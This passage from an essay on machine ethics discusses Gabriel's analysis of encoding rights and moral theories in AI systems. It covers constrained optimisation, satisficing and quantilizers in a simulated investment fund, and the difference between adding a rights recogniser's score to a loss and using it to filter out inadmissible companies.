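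Gabriel considers constrained optimisation perhaps the most promising way to represent rights, but notes that designers would have to specify the constraints fully in advance and that trained agents tend to satisfy them only approximately. Theories based on reasons were even harder to implement when he wrote in 2020, because they require an agent to understand what a reason is and to test it hypothetically. Language models can now discuss reasons at length, which makes the obstacle smaller, but the ability to discuss a reason doesn't guarantee the ability to act on it.

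Some moral theories require only enough of a good thing, which is called satisficing. Gabriel mentions a similar design, the quantilizer, which treats a top tier of good options as equally acceptable instead of always taking the best. In the worst case that Beale and colleagues simulated, a fund that picked at random from the 200 most profitable strategies would choose an unethical one less than half as often as a fund that always took the best, but it would give up some profit. It would still choose an unethical strategy far more often than a fund that picked at random from the whole set, which would do so 10% of the time.

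Gabriel's argument applies to some parts of a supervised system more than others. A recogniser learns to reproduce labels, and these can come from a Kantian as easily as from a utilitarian, so minimising its wrong predictions about rights is not the same as maximising happiness. Gabriel's worry applies once a designer multiplies the recogniser's score by λ and adds it to the fund's loss, because a large enough profit can then outweigh a violation of rights. If the designer instead uses the score to remove companies before the network chooses, as with the inadmissible actions of Drechsler and Plump, no profit can bring back a company the recogniser has excluded. But the recogniser's training still treats its mistakes as interchangeable, so it will miss one abused workforce if that lets it classify two other companies correctly.
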